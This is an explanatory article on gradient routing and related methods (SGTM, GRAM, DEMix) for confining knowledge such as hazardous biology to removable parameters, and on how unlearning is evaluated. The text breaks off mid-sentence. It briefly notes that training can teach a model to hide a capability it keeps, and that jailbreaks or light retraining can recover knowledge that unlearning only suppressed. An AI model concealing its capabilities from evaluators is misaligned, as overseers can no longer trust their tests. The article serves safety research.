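# Gradient routing: confining behaviors to chosen parameters, and what it shows about how neural networks organize themselves

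## What it means for a behavior to sit in one part of a network

Gradient routing is a method of training neural networks in which the trainer decides which parts of the network may learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Routing* (2024) as a way to concentrate a particular capability in a chosen region, so that deleting the region deletes the capability. Developers could use this to release models that lack, for example, the knowledge needed to build biological weapons. The method also raises the question of whether capabilities and habits have locations at all in networks trained the usual way. Both subjects require a definition of "location", which in turn requires some background on how networks learn.

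### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that are adjusted during training. Small language models have tens of millions of them and large ones have many billions. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Running an input through all the layers to get an output is called a forward pass. The numbers that the neurons produce along the way are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay the same once training ends.

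Training starts from random parameters. A language model has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a formula called the loss scores each prediction: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If a weight has a slope of +0.3, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003, so training lowers the weight a little. One step of training is

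θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss on the current examples, ∇L for its gradient and η for a small number that sets the size of the step.

Backpropagation computes the slopes. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it. By default, every parameter that influenced the output can receive a slope, so one example may change weights throughout the network. During backpropagation, gradient routing blocks some of the slopes for some of the examples.

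Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text first (pre-training) and then on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning). Researchers also use fine-tuning to find out what an edited model still contains.

### The parts that a trainer can set aside

Most current language models are Transformers. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of blocks that each add something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each block contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP processes each position separately, using a wide layer of neurons that read from the vector and write back into it.

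To reserve space for a capability, a trainer usually sets aside attention heads and MLP neurons. The reserved parameters are called the designated region, and the rest are the core parameters. In one experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. Embeddings are hard to divide because the same token can appear in any kind of text, and Shilov and colleagues leave them out of the designated region unless they state otherwise.

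Another way to make room for a new skill is to add an adapter, a small set of new parameters, and train only those while the existing weights stay frozen. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. It is less clear whether the adapter contained the new skill, because a few new parameters may simply bring out something that the frozen weights could already do.

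Whichever of these parts is used, the trainer has to specify the unwanted behavior through examples. Forget data are examples of what the trainer wants to be able to remove, and retain data are examples of what the model must keep. Cloud and colleagues, working with simple children's stories, put every story containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or one of their plurals into the forget set, which came to 20% of the data, and the rest into the retain set. Real text seldom divides so neatly, so Shilov and colleagues also allow for unlabeled data, for documents on which a classifier is unsure.

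### Three tests of localization

The natural way to test whether a model's knowledge of virology sits in a certain region is ablation, which means setting the region's parameters or outputs to zero, or deleting them. The claim holds up if the knowledge disappears (the removal test), everything else still works (the selectivity test), and the knowledge does not come back after a little retraining (the relearning test). A region can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

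The removal test is the easiest to run. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) scores it by relative retention, the fraction of the original accuracy that remains after ablation. Passing means little without the relearning test, because a model can stop showing knowledge that is still in its weights. Refusal training, for example, can make a model decline to explain how to culture a pathogen, but a reworded request or some fine-tuning can still bring out the answer.

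Selectivity is meaningful only if deleting a region removes the unwanted capability, since deleting a region that does nothing also leaves the rest of the model intact. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, examined LLMU and RMU, two methods of unlearning, which means editing a finished model so that it loses specific knowledge. Both methods noticeably damaged the models' general abilities, LLMU more so overall.

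Some damage of this kind may be unavoidable, because capabilities can be entangled, meaning that they depend on the same internal features. For example, much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one of two entangled capabilities may necessarily harm the other, and hope only to do less harm for the same amount of removal. So when removing one capability also damages others, the trainer may have picked a poor region, or there may be no good region to pick.

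A model can do well on the relearning test simply because an edit has damaged it so badly that it learns everything slowly, including the forgotten knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates this kind of collapse from real resistance to relearning by measuring structural change in the surrounding domain as well as in the forgotten topic. The same experiments show that an edit with a narrower effect can still be shallow, leaving the knowledge easy to restore. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on the data to be forgotten while keeping its activations on other text the same. After a modest amount of retraining, the RMU model regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained about 30.

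Retraining a model on the forgotten material may just teach it again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested models on facts left out of the retraining. They took sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the retraining facts don't help the model guess the others, accuracy above chance has to come from information still in the weights. When unlearning lowered accuracy elsewhere by at most 5%, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts from pre-training.

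Deeb and Roger also give the strictest definition of removal in this literature. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from the weights one actually gets. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so accuracy after retraining stands in for it.

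Drawing on earlier work, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests that knowledge comes back so easily because unlearning by fine-tuning disables a shared pathway for retrieving facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. Retraining on a few of them would then reopen the pathway for the rest. That would also explain why Doshi and Stickland could almost fully restore the lost performance by training on unrelated data. In an extreme case, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an edited model in which a memorized secret returned after a single gradient step on that secret.

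"Slight retraining" is a vague standard, and Deeb and Roger complain, with some justification, that a count of retraining steps has no baseline. A model that never saw the forget data can serve as that baseline. When Shilov and colleagues retrained models on biology text, a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens to reach the same loss that a model trained from the start on strictly filtered text reached after 92 million. If a capability is well localized, a model should need about as much training to relearn it after ablation as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

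### Three distinctions

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition, or propensity, is a tendency to do it. Most evaluations of unlearning look at outputs, but Deeb and Roger point out that outputs show only the model's propensity to use knowledge, which may disappear while the knowledge remains. In the talk *Gradient Routing* (2024), Turner describes a similar problem in training, where penalizing a model for displaying a capability on certain data can create an incentive to keep the capability but not show it on that data. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI also separates the two, requiring developers to examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as its capabilities.

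In the relearning test, a quick return is weaker evidence against localization for a disposition than for a capability. If knowledge of virology returns after a few steps of retraining, it was almost certainly still in the network. But suppose a trainer really has confined a habit of flattering the user to one region and deleted it. The model can still write flattery on request, and a little fine-tuning might turn that ability back into a habit.

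It also matters whether the researcher found the region after training or chose it beforehand. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical search, which runs labeled examples of one type of task through a frozen model, adds up the size of each parameter's gradient, ranks the parameters within each weight matrix and keeps the top few percent. This method always returns a region, even if the capability is spread evenly over the whole network, so ablation and the other tests are needed to show that the capability is localized. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does ablate what it finds, and traces particular capabilities to small sets of attention heads. Its stated goal is to locate capabilities by damaging them, which is more modest than removing them permanently.

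The region that carries a skill can also change when a model is optimized. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* takes a region found for coding in a reference model, optimizes the model, and then ablates the same region again. If the model can still write code, that region alone no longer carries the skill. A new search may select different parameters, so the researchers separately ablate the parameters selected by both searches, by only the old one, and by only the new one.

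With gradient routing, the trainer instead chooses the region first and then shapes the learning to fit it. Cloud and colleagues suspect that this is easier. They cite a finding that models pruned to remove a concept relearn it very quickly, and suggest that the pruning missed some of the relevant parts of the network because it is so hard to locate them exactly after training.

The last distinction, between a set of parameters and a direction in activation space, is the easiest to lose. At any point in a Transformer the residual stream is a vector x, the sum of the token's embedding e and the outputs o₁, o₂, … of all the heads and MLPs so far. A direction v is a fixed pattern across the entries of that vector, and the strength of the pattern is

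v · x = v · e + v · o₁ + v · o₂ + …

Researchers often find that a trait corresponds to a direction v in a model's activations. Adding v to the activations makes the model act out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews several such results, including "persona vectors" for traits like sycophancy and an "Assistant Axis" that tracks how far a model is behaving as a helpful AI assistant. But the activation along v can be the sum of small contributions from every part of the network, so finding a direction for a trait doesn't show that the trait sits in one part.

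The absence of a readable direction also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes, simple classifiers that read information off activations, do poorly on models treated with RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) still extract the knowledge. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe that the field has learned a good deal about the representations inside networks but much less about how the weights compute with them. When they broke a small language model's weights into simple pieces, the pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A list of whole heads may therefore be a poor way to describe where some behaviors sit.

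### The question for ordinary training

The loss in ordinary training depends only on the network's outputs. Two bilingual networks that make identical predictions therefore get the same loss, even if one has all its Spanish in 64 neurons and the other has it spread through every layer. Training may still be more likely to produce one than the other. For instance, a neuron whose output is zero throughout an example generally passes back no gradient from it, so different subjects might collect in different neurons without anyone arranging it.

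The same question applies to characters. Marks and colleagues argue that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many kinds of people and fictional figures, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users then talk to. The model is something like an author, with the Assistant as one of its characters.

If a harmful character or a bad habit had its own parameters, a developer could find and delete them with little effect on anything else the network does. But when the unwanted behavior shares parameters with useful behavior, deletion will either damage the useful behavior or leave the unwanted one easy to restore by retraining.

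Whether characters share parameters also affects what each one can do. Marks and colleagues expect the underlying model's abilities to limit how well a character's intentions are carried out, which is how they explain an otherwise competent Assistant claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If all characters run on the same parameters, whatever the model learned from any text is in principle available to each of them, and a malicious character could be as good a chemist as the helpful one. If characters have their own parameters, a skill learned with one might be missing from another, and a developer who tested only the Assistant could underestimate the model's abilities. Even characters that share parameters may not perform equally well. A model that is strong at chess can also play the part of a beginner, whose moves reveal little about how well the model could play.

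## How gradient routing decides which parameters learn from which examples

As backpropagation sends the learning signal back through the network, gradient routing multiplies it by weights that depend on the example. For instance, when the next word is "virus", a trainer could let the signal reach 80 chosen neurons in a layer and block it for all the others. The other neurons still help predict the word, but they don't learn from it.

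### A weight on every connection

Cloud and colleagues define the method on a computational graph. Each number in the calculation is a node, including the inputs, the parameters, the activations and the loss L. An edge runs from node v to node u if the network uses v directly to compute u. The learning signal that reaches v on example i, which they call the routed derivative, is

gᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v→u) · gᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

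The sum runs over the nodes u that v feeds into. ∂u/∂v is the slope of u with respect to v, and αᵢ(v→u) is the weight the trainer has chosen for the edge from v to u on example i. At the loss, gᵢ(L) = 1. When every α is 1, the formula is the chain rule and gives the ordinary gradient. The training algorithm updates the parameters with the routed derivatives just as it would with ordinary gradients.

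A weight of zero closes one path, but the signal may still reach the same node by another. In a Transformer, the residual stream runs past every block, so if a trainer stops the signal through an MLP's neurons, the layers before that MLP can still learn from the example through the stream.

Storing a separate weight for every edge and every example would take a lot of memory, so Cloud and colleagues sort the examples into a few groups, give each group one mask (a list of weights), and apply the masks at only a few layers. The extra multiplications add very little computation compared with the network's matrix multiplications. A group can be a class of images, a set of tokens or, as in an experiment with a gridworld agent, a set of whole episodes.

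Trainers have no formula for choosing masks. Cloud and colleagues compare the choice to designing a network's architecture, which people do by intuition and small experiments. The chosen region of the network has to be large enough to learn whatever the trainer routes to it. Some divisions also go against the way networks tend to learn, and need extra pressure during training to maintain them.

### The line of code

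In PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, the whole intervention takes one line after each masked layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` holds the layer's activations and `mask` holds a weight for each of them. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. In the forward pass the two terms add up to `act`, because mask + (1 − mask) = 1, so the mask doesn't change what the next layer receives. In the backward pass the detached term contributes nothing, so the gradient passed back through `act` is multiplied by `mask`.

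A mask value of 1 means normal learning, 0 means none, and 0.3 means that 30% of the gradient gets through. The value can also be negative. With a mask of −0.75, the forward pass computes −0.75 × act + 1.75 × act, which still equals `act`, but the gradient is reversed. The weights that feed those neurons then move in the direction that makes the prediction worse. Trainers can use this to push a concept out of the part of the network they intend to keep.

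### A network with two hidden units

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is enough to show what the masks do to the weights. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, and the output is the sum of the two units' activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. The input is 1 and all four weights are 0.5, so each unit contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the output is 0.5. The target is 1, the loss is ½(output − target)², and the learning rate is 1. The trainer wants unit 2 to learn this example and plans to delete unit 2 afterward.

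The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Multiplying by the other factor on each path gives −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for all four weights. Ordinary training subtracts this from each weight, which raises them all to 0.75. Each unit now contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so removing unit 2 leaves an output of 0.5625. Before training, unit 1 alone gave 0.25, so much of what the network learned from the example is in unit 1.

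If the trainer instead detaches the activation of unit 1, the unit's incoming weight gets no gradient and stays at 0.5. Its outgoing weight lies between the detached activation and the output, so backpropagation still gives it a slope of −0.25, and it rises to 0.75. After unit 2 is deleted, the output is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. To keep unit 1 unchanged, the trainer has to zero the gradients of both its weights, and the output after deletion is then 0.25.

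| Training step | Incoming weight of unit 1 | Outgoing weight of unit 1 | Output with both units | Output without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| Activation of unit 1 detached | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.375 |
| Activation of unit 1 masked with −0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.234 |
| Parameter gradients of unit 1 zeroed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.25 |

With the negative mask, the incoming weight falls enough to outweigh the rise in the outgoing weight, so unit 1 ends up slightly further from the target than it started.

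### Masking activations and masking parameters

Cloud and colleagues mask activations in all their experiments. Shilov and colleagues mask parameters instead, in a variant called SGTM (selective gradient masking). On forget data, they run backpropagation normally, then set the gradients of all the core parameters to zero before the update. The general formula covers this too, because parameters are nodes in the graph and a trainer can put the zeros on the edges that leave them. As Cloud and colleagues note, masking parameters amounts to choosing a learning rate for every parameter on every example.

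A Transformer's MLP has a matrix of outgoing weights that write its neurons' activations into the residual stream, and each attention layer has a similar matrix. When the trainer masks only the activations, forget data can still change these matrices, including the parts that remain after ablation. Masking parameters can prevent this, as the table shows.

The other advantage of parameter masks is that they keep the slopes for earlier layers correct, because backpropagation computes every slope before the trainer discards any. Suppose that the input of 1 in the two-unit network came from an earlier weight of 1. The slope for that weight should be −0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = −0.25, because it affects the output through both units. Detaching unit 1 cuts one of those paths and leaves a slope of −0.125, which is wrong for a weight that the trainer does want to update. If the two paths had contributed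 slopes of opposite sign, the earlier weight might even have moved the wrong way.

Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. With activation masks, the model finished training with losses, on both biology and everything else, about as high as those of a model trained without the biology articles had been a fifth of the way through its training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask type, though, because the activation-masked version also left some layers unmasked.

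To isolate the effect of the outgoing weights, Shilov and colleagues also tested a version that masked parameters but let forget data update the outgoing matrices. It did somewhat better on other topics than full SGTM, but at the same loss on those topics it retained more biology knowledge. The value of 0.375 illustrates this kind of leak.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues apply gradient routing to language models in three steps. First, they add new neurons with random weights to some of the MLPs (Expand). Then they train the whole model from scratch, using masks to steer what it learns on forget data toward the new neurons (Route). Finally, they delete the new neurons, which returns the model to its original size (Ablate).

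Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the eight MLPs in a model trained on children's stories. The new neurons always learned at the normal rate. For the original neurons in those layers, the mask weight depended on the token. It ranged from 1 down to −0.75, and was lower for tokens that were more common in the forget stories than in the others. "The" is common everywhere and got a weight of about 1, while "tree" appeared only in the forget stories and got −0.75. Most tokens fell somewhere between, such as "bird", which was about four times as common in the forget stories and got a weight of about 0.27. These weights don't depend on context, and Cloud and colleagues expect that some problems will require masks that take the surrounding text into account.

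The researchers chose MLP neurons partly because earlier work had found evidence that models store facts there. They also tried attention heads, but deleting those badly hurt the model's performance on retain data. Deleting MLP neurons did less damage, but still some, so they then fine-tuned the model briefly on 64 retain stories and kept the version with the lowest loss, which usually appeared within two steps.

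A control model went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning, but without routing. Deleting its extra neurons made almost no difference, so the effect in the routed model comes from the masks.

The other check tested whether the negative weights only teach the model to avoid certain words. During training, these weights could lead the original neurons to lower the probability of "tree" while the new neurons raise it. Deleting the new neurons would then leave a model that avoids the word but still knows about forests. In preliminary measurements, Cloud and colleagues compared the ablated models with a model that had never seen the forget stories. The ablated models did worse than that model on the forget-story tokens that the masks had not targeted, and better on the tokens that the masks had targeted. If the ablated models were only suppressing particular words, the pattern would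 have been the opposite.

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The clearest demonstration of the method uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses each image of 28 × 28 pixels into 32 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers. They wanted the top 16 numbers to represent only the digits 0–4 and the bottom 16 only the digits 5–9.

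They masked gradients at the encoder's output, so that the reconstruction error on images of 0–4 could train the encoder only through the top half of the code, and the error on images of 5–9 only through the bottom half. The decoder always received all 32 numbers of the code. The loss also included a penalty on the sum of the code's absolute values (an L1 penalty), which favors codes with many zeros. A second penalty discouraged correlations between the two halves.

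To see what each half of the code contained, they trained two more decoders, called certificates, on all ten digits. Each certificate received only one half, and its training did not change the encoder. If the certificate for the bottom half can't rebuild a 3 even after training on thousands of 3s, the bottom half probably contains little information about them. This test is stricter than deleting the top half and checking whether the original decoder fails, since that decoder might fail only because it had never been trained on half a code.

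The split worked. The certificate for the bottom half reconstructed the digits 5–9 with an average error of 0.08 per pixel. Its error on 0–4 was 0.32, and it produced nearly the same image for all of those digits. The certificate for the top half showed the reverse.

Variations on the experiment reveal which parts of the setup did the work. The errors below are for the bottom-half certificate, averaged over 20 runs:

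| Training of the encoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, one decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, stronger L1 penalty on the bottom half | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, images of 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
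| No routing, weaker L1 penalty, images of 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The most informative result is that the encoder trained only on the digits 5–9, without penalties, could still represent 0–4. Its code contained enough information to rebuild those digits as accurately as the ones it was trained on. Presumably this is because digits consist of similar strokes and curves, so a code that can describe an 8 can also describe a 3.

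Routing without penalties also fails to split the digits between the two halves. With one decoder for each group of digits, the bottom half learned only from 5–9 but still contained everything needed for 0–4. With a shared decoder, the bottom half became useless for all ten digits. Routing determines which examples train a region but not what else the region can do after learning from them.

The L1 penalty closes the gap, probably because the masks apply only to the reconstruction error. On an image of a 3, the bottom half of the code isn't trained to help with the reconstruction but is still penalized, so the only pressure on it is toward zero. Without routing, though, the penalties didn't split the code when the encoder trained on all ten digits.

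Cloud and colleagues call separate features for different digits "unnatural" and say that the clean split required heavy penalties and a setup without rotated or otherwise altered images. Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar numbers but less striking pictures. They also split the code into ten parts, one for each digit.

They also repeated the experiment with a larger network that sorted color photographs into 100 classes, routing 50 classes to each half of its internal channels. The halves again specialized strongly, but the network became significantly less accurate. Rough tests suggested that in this experiment the routing caused both the specialization and the drop in accuracy, and the penalty only sharpened the specialization.

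### One dimension for California

In the second demonstration, Cloud and colleagues tried to choose a direction in activation space before training, so that nobody would have to search for it afterward. They trained a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Whenever the next token was " California" (with its leading space), they blocked the gradient through every dimension of the residual stream except one in layers 6 to 18. They trained on all other tokens normally.

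Afterward they examined the table that converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. The table has one row of numbers per token, and they ranked the tokens by how closely their rows lined up with the reserved dimension. " California" came first, then other forms of the word, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Further down the top 300 were Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with some apparent noise such as "timeout" and "villain". Many related words had lined up with the dimension even though the masks had targeted only one token.

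The reserved dimension also affected the text the model generated. Its negative direction happened to correspond to California, so the researchers subtracted 30 from it after layer 10 during generation. Four of the five steered samples in the paper mention California, including one about its wine industry and one about its agriculture, and the fifth is about the nervous system. None of the five samples generated without the change mentions California.

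Cloud and colleagues conclude that routing a narrow set of tokens can localize a broader concept. The list of words is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because language models generally give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Wherever the model represented "California", it was likely to represent "Oregon" nearby. The steering results show that the dimension can make the model write about California. Cloud and colleagues didn't test whether the model's knowledge of California depends on the dimension, which would require deleting it and then asking the model about Sacramento, for example.

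### Modular networks, experts and adapters

Researchers were building networks out of specialized parts decades before gradient routing. In a mixture of experts, which dates back to 1991, a layer contains several subnetworks (the experts) and a routing function that sends each input to one or a few of them. The network usually learns the routing function during training, and nobody decides in advance what each expert will specialize in.

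In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) chose each expert's specialty themselves. They divided their training text by source into eight domains, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. They then replaced every MLP in a Transformer with eight experts, one for each domain. During training, a document's domain label determined which expert in each layer processed it, so a court opinion trained only the legal experts and the attention layers and embeddings that all the domains share.

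To remove a domain, one switches off its experts. Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so higher is worse. In their smallest model, switching off a domain's experts raised the average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on it. The removal was nearly complete by this measure, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee forgetting, because every domain also trained the shared attention layers and embeddings.

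In DEMix, only one expert processes each document during training, and only that expert learns from it. With gradient routing, the designated region can take part in every prediction, regardless of which parameters learn from the example. Core parameters can therefore use the designated region's features during training, whereas a DEMix expert has no access to what another expert has learned and may have to learn it again. This difference is important when some of the forget data are unlabeled.

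With adapters, all the parameters take part in the forward pass, but only the new ones learn. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM treats forget data in the same way, with the core parameters as the frozen model and the designated region as the adapter. But an ordinary adapter is added to a model that has already learned its representations, while gradient routing can start from random weights and switch between regions from one example to the next. Gradient routing also resembles PackNet, a method for learning a series of tasks that frees parameters the earlier tasks don't need and trains them on the next task. PackNet identifies the free parameters algorithmically, whereas in gradient routing the trainer decides where each kind of data goes.

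More recent work combines these approaches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains two adapters at once, one to keep and one to delete. Both are active when the model computes its loss, and masks determine which of them learns. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masks to a mixture of experts. The attention layers and embeddings stay frozen. Hazardous text trains only a set of removable experts, and general text trains only the original ones. On general text, the removable experts are also switched off in the forward pass so the original experts learn to work without them.

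## Training language models with removable knowledge

A developer who wants a model without knowledge of virology can leave virology out of the training text. If the text is labeled correctly, no other method is likely to do much better. Cloud and colleagues treat such a filtered model as the gold standard.

Filtering has two practical problems. The first is that training sets are so large that developers have to label them with classifiers that use little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and a developer who relies on it discards over 8% of the training text. The second problem is that every user gets the same model. A company that wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers but not to the public has to train two models, and each further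 combination of subjects requires another. Several newer methods therefore try to produce one or more filtered models from a single training run on all the text.

### Selective gradient masking

SGTM, the variant of gradient routing that masks parameters, starts by dividing the parameters of every Transformer block into reserved and core parameters. For each reserved attention head, the reserved parameters include the weights that determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them, as well as the part of the output matrix that writes its result into the residual stream. For each reserved MLP neuron, they include its incoming and outgoing weights. All other parameters are core.

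The trainer then sorts the text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | The whole network runs | The trainer zeroes the core gradients | Designated region |
| Labeled retain data | The designated region is zero | Normal | Core |
| Unlabeled data | The whole network runs | Normal | Both |

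Switching off the designated region on retain data trains the core parameters to work without it. Otherwise they could come to rely on the region (co-adaptation), and deleting it would damage the model's other abilities. With SGTM, the trainer finishes the model by setting the region's parameters to zero at the end of training.

Labeled forget data therefore do not change the core, but unlabeled text can change any parameter, and some of it may contain the knowledge the trainer wants to remove.

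Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They assigned each article the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest out of 64. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They used a random tenth of the other articles as retain data and treated the rest as unlabeled. In each of the model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

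Two models trained on filtered data served as baselines for the SGTM model. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which probably contain most of the biology that the topic labels miss. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the SGTM model, so extra text on other subjects replaced the missing articles.

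Losses are hard to compare directly because lowering a loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used it to find the compute an ordinary model would need to reach a given loss. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute.

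| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighboring sciences. It made training about 5% less efficient on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper), while the filtered models gained from the extra general text. At any given loss on the other subjects, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model.

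The weak filter still looks competitive. It removed four points less but lost only 7% on the neighboring sciences. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers could make filtering seem practical, but they argue that large models learn so efficiently that a few documents missed by a filter might be enough to teach them something dangerous. The 254-million-parameter model is too small to test that claim. It is also too small to get meaningful scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, so the comparison relies entirely on losses.

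A high loss can be misleading if it comes from a few tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probabilities. Before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues trained a correction to the score of each token in every model's vocabulary, which removes the worst of these cases. They also examined the loss on each token and found that it was moderately higher across much of the biology text, with no small group of extreme values. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget topic.

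### Relearning biology

In the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on equal parts biology and other text. They counted how many biology tokens each model needed to reach the loss of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
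| SGTM | 92 million |

The biology articles in the training set contained about 137 million tokens, so the SGTM model had to be trained on the equivalent of two thirds of them to catch up. SGTM meets the standard set by a model that never had the knowledge.

The SGTM model might have learned biology slowly only because it was a slightly worse model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models from an earlier point in training, when their losses on general knowledge were about as high as SGTM's. SGTM then needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

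The SGTM model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the designated region was deleted, so it had never become good at the subject. The region's one head and 64 neurons per block were probably too few to learn it, and the core parameters couldn't adjust to help. The experiment therefore shows that SGTM kept biology out of the core, but it is much weaker evidence that biology collected in the designated region.

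Looser settings move more of the knowledge into the removable part. Shilov and colleagues enlarged the region to 256 neurons per block and let biology text update the embeddings and the outgoing MLP weights. With these settings, the penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after it. The model was fairly competent in biology, and deleting the region removed most of that competence, although the model kept more than either filtered model had learned.

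### One module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each restricted domain beside the main MLP in every block. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core MLP, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Attention, embeddings and everything else outside the modules are core parameters. After training, a developer can serve a model with virology to one customer and without it to another by changing a single m.

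Each training batch comes with a label, and two probabilities determine what happens to it:

- On a batch from a restricted domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module always learns from the batch. The core parameters learn from it with probability p_as, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread.
- On a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. With probability p_cr, the core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

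The auxiliary spread lets the core learn whatever is generally useful in the domain text, such as the grammar of a virology paper. The core robustness serves a similar purpose to SGTM's treatment of retain data. If general text always ran without the modules, the core would work well alone, but switching on a module could disrupt it, while if the text always ran with a module, the core could come to depend on it. Both probabilities involve trade-offs, so Roland and colleagues use intermediate values.

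GRAM therefore lets much more of the data on removable topics update the core than SGTM does. In the largest experiments, p_as is 0.5, so about half of the batches on viruses or cyberattacks update every core parameter.

### The compute ratio

Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute, but they use the learning curve of one ordinary model instead of the final losses of several. During the training of this baseline model, they measure its loss on each domain about 100 times and fit the curve

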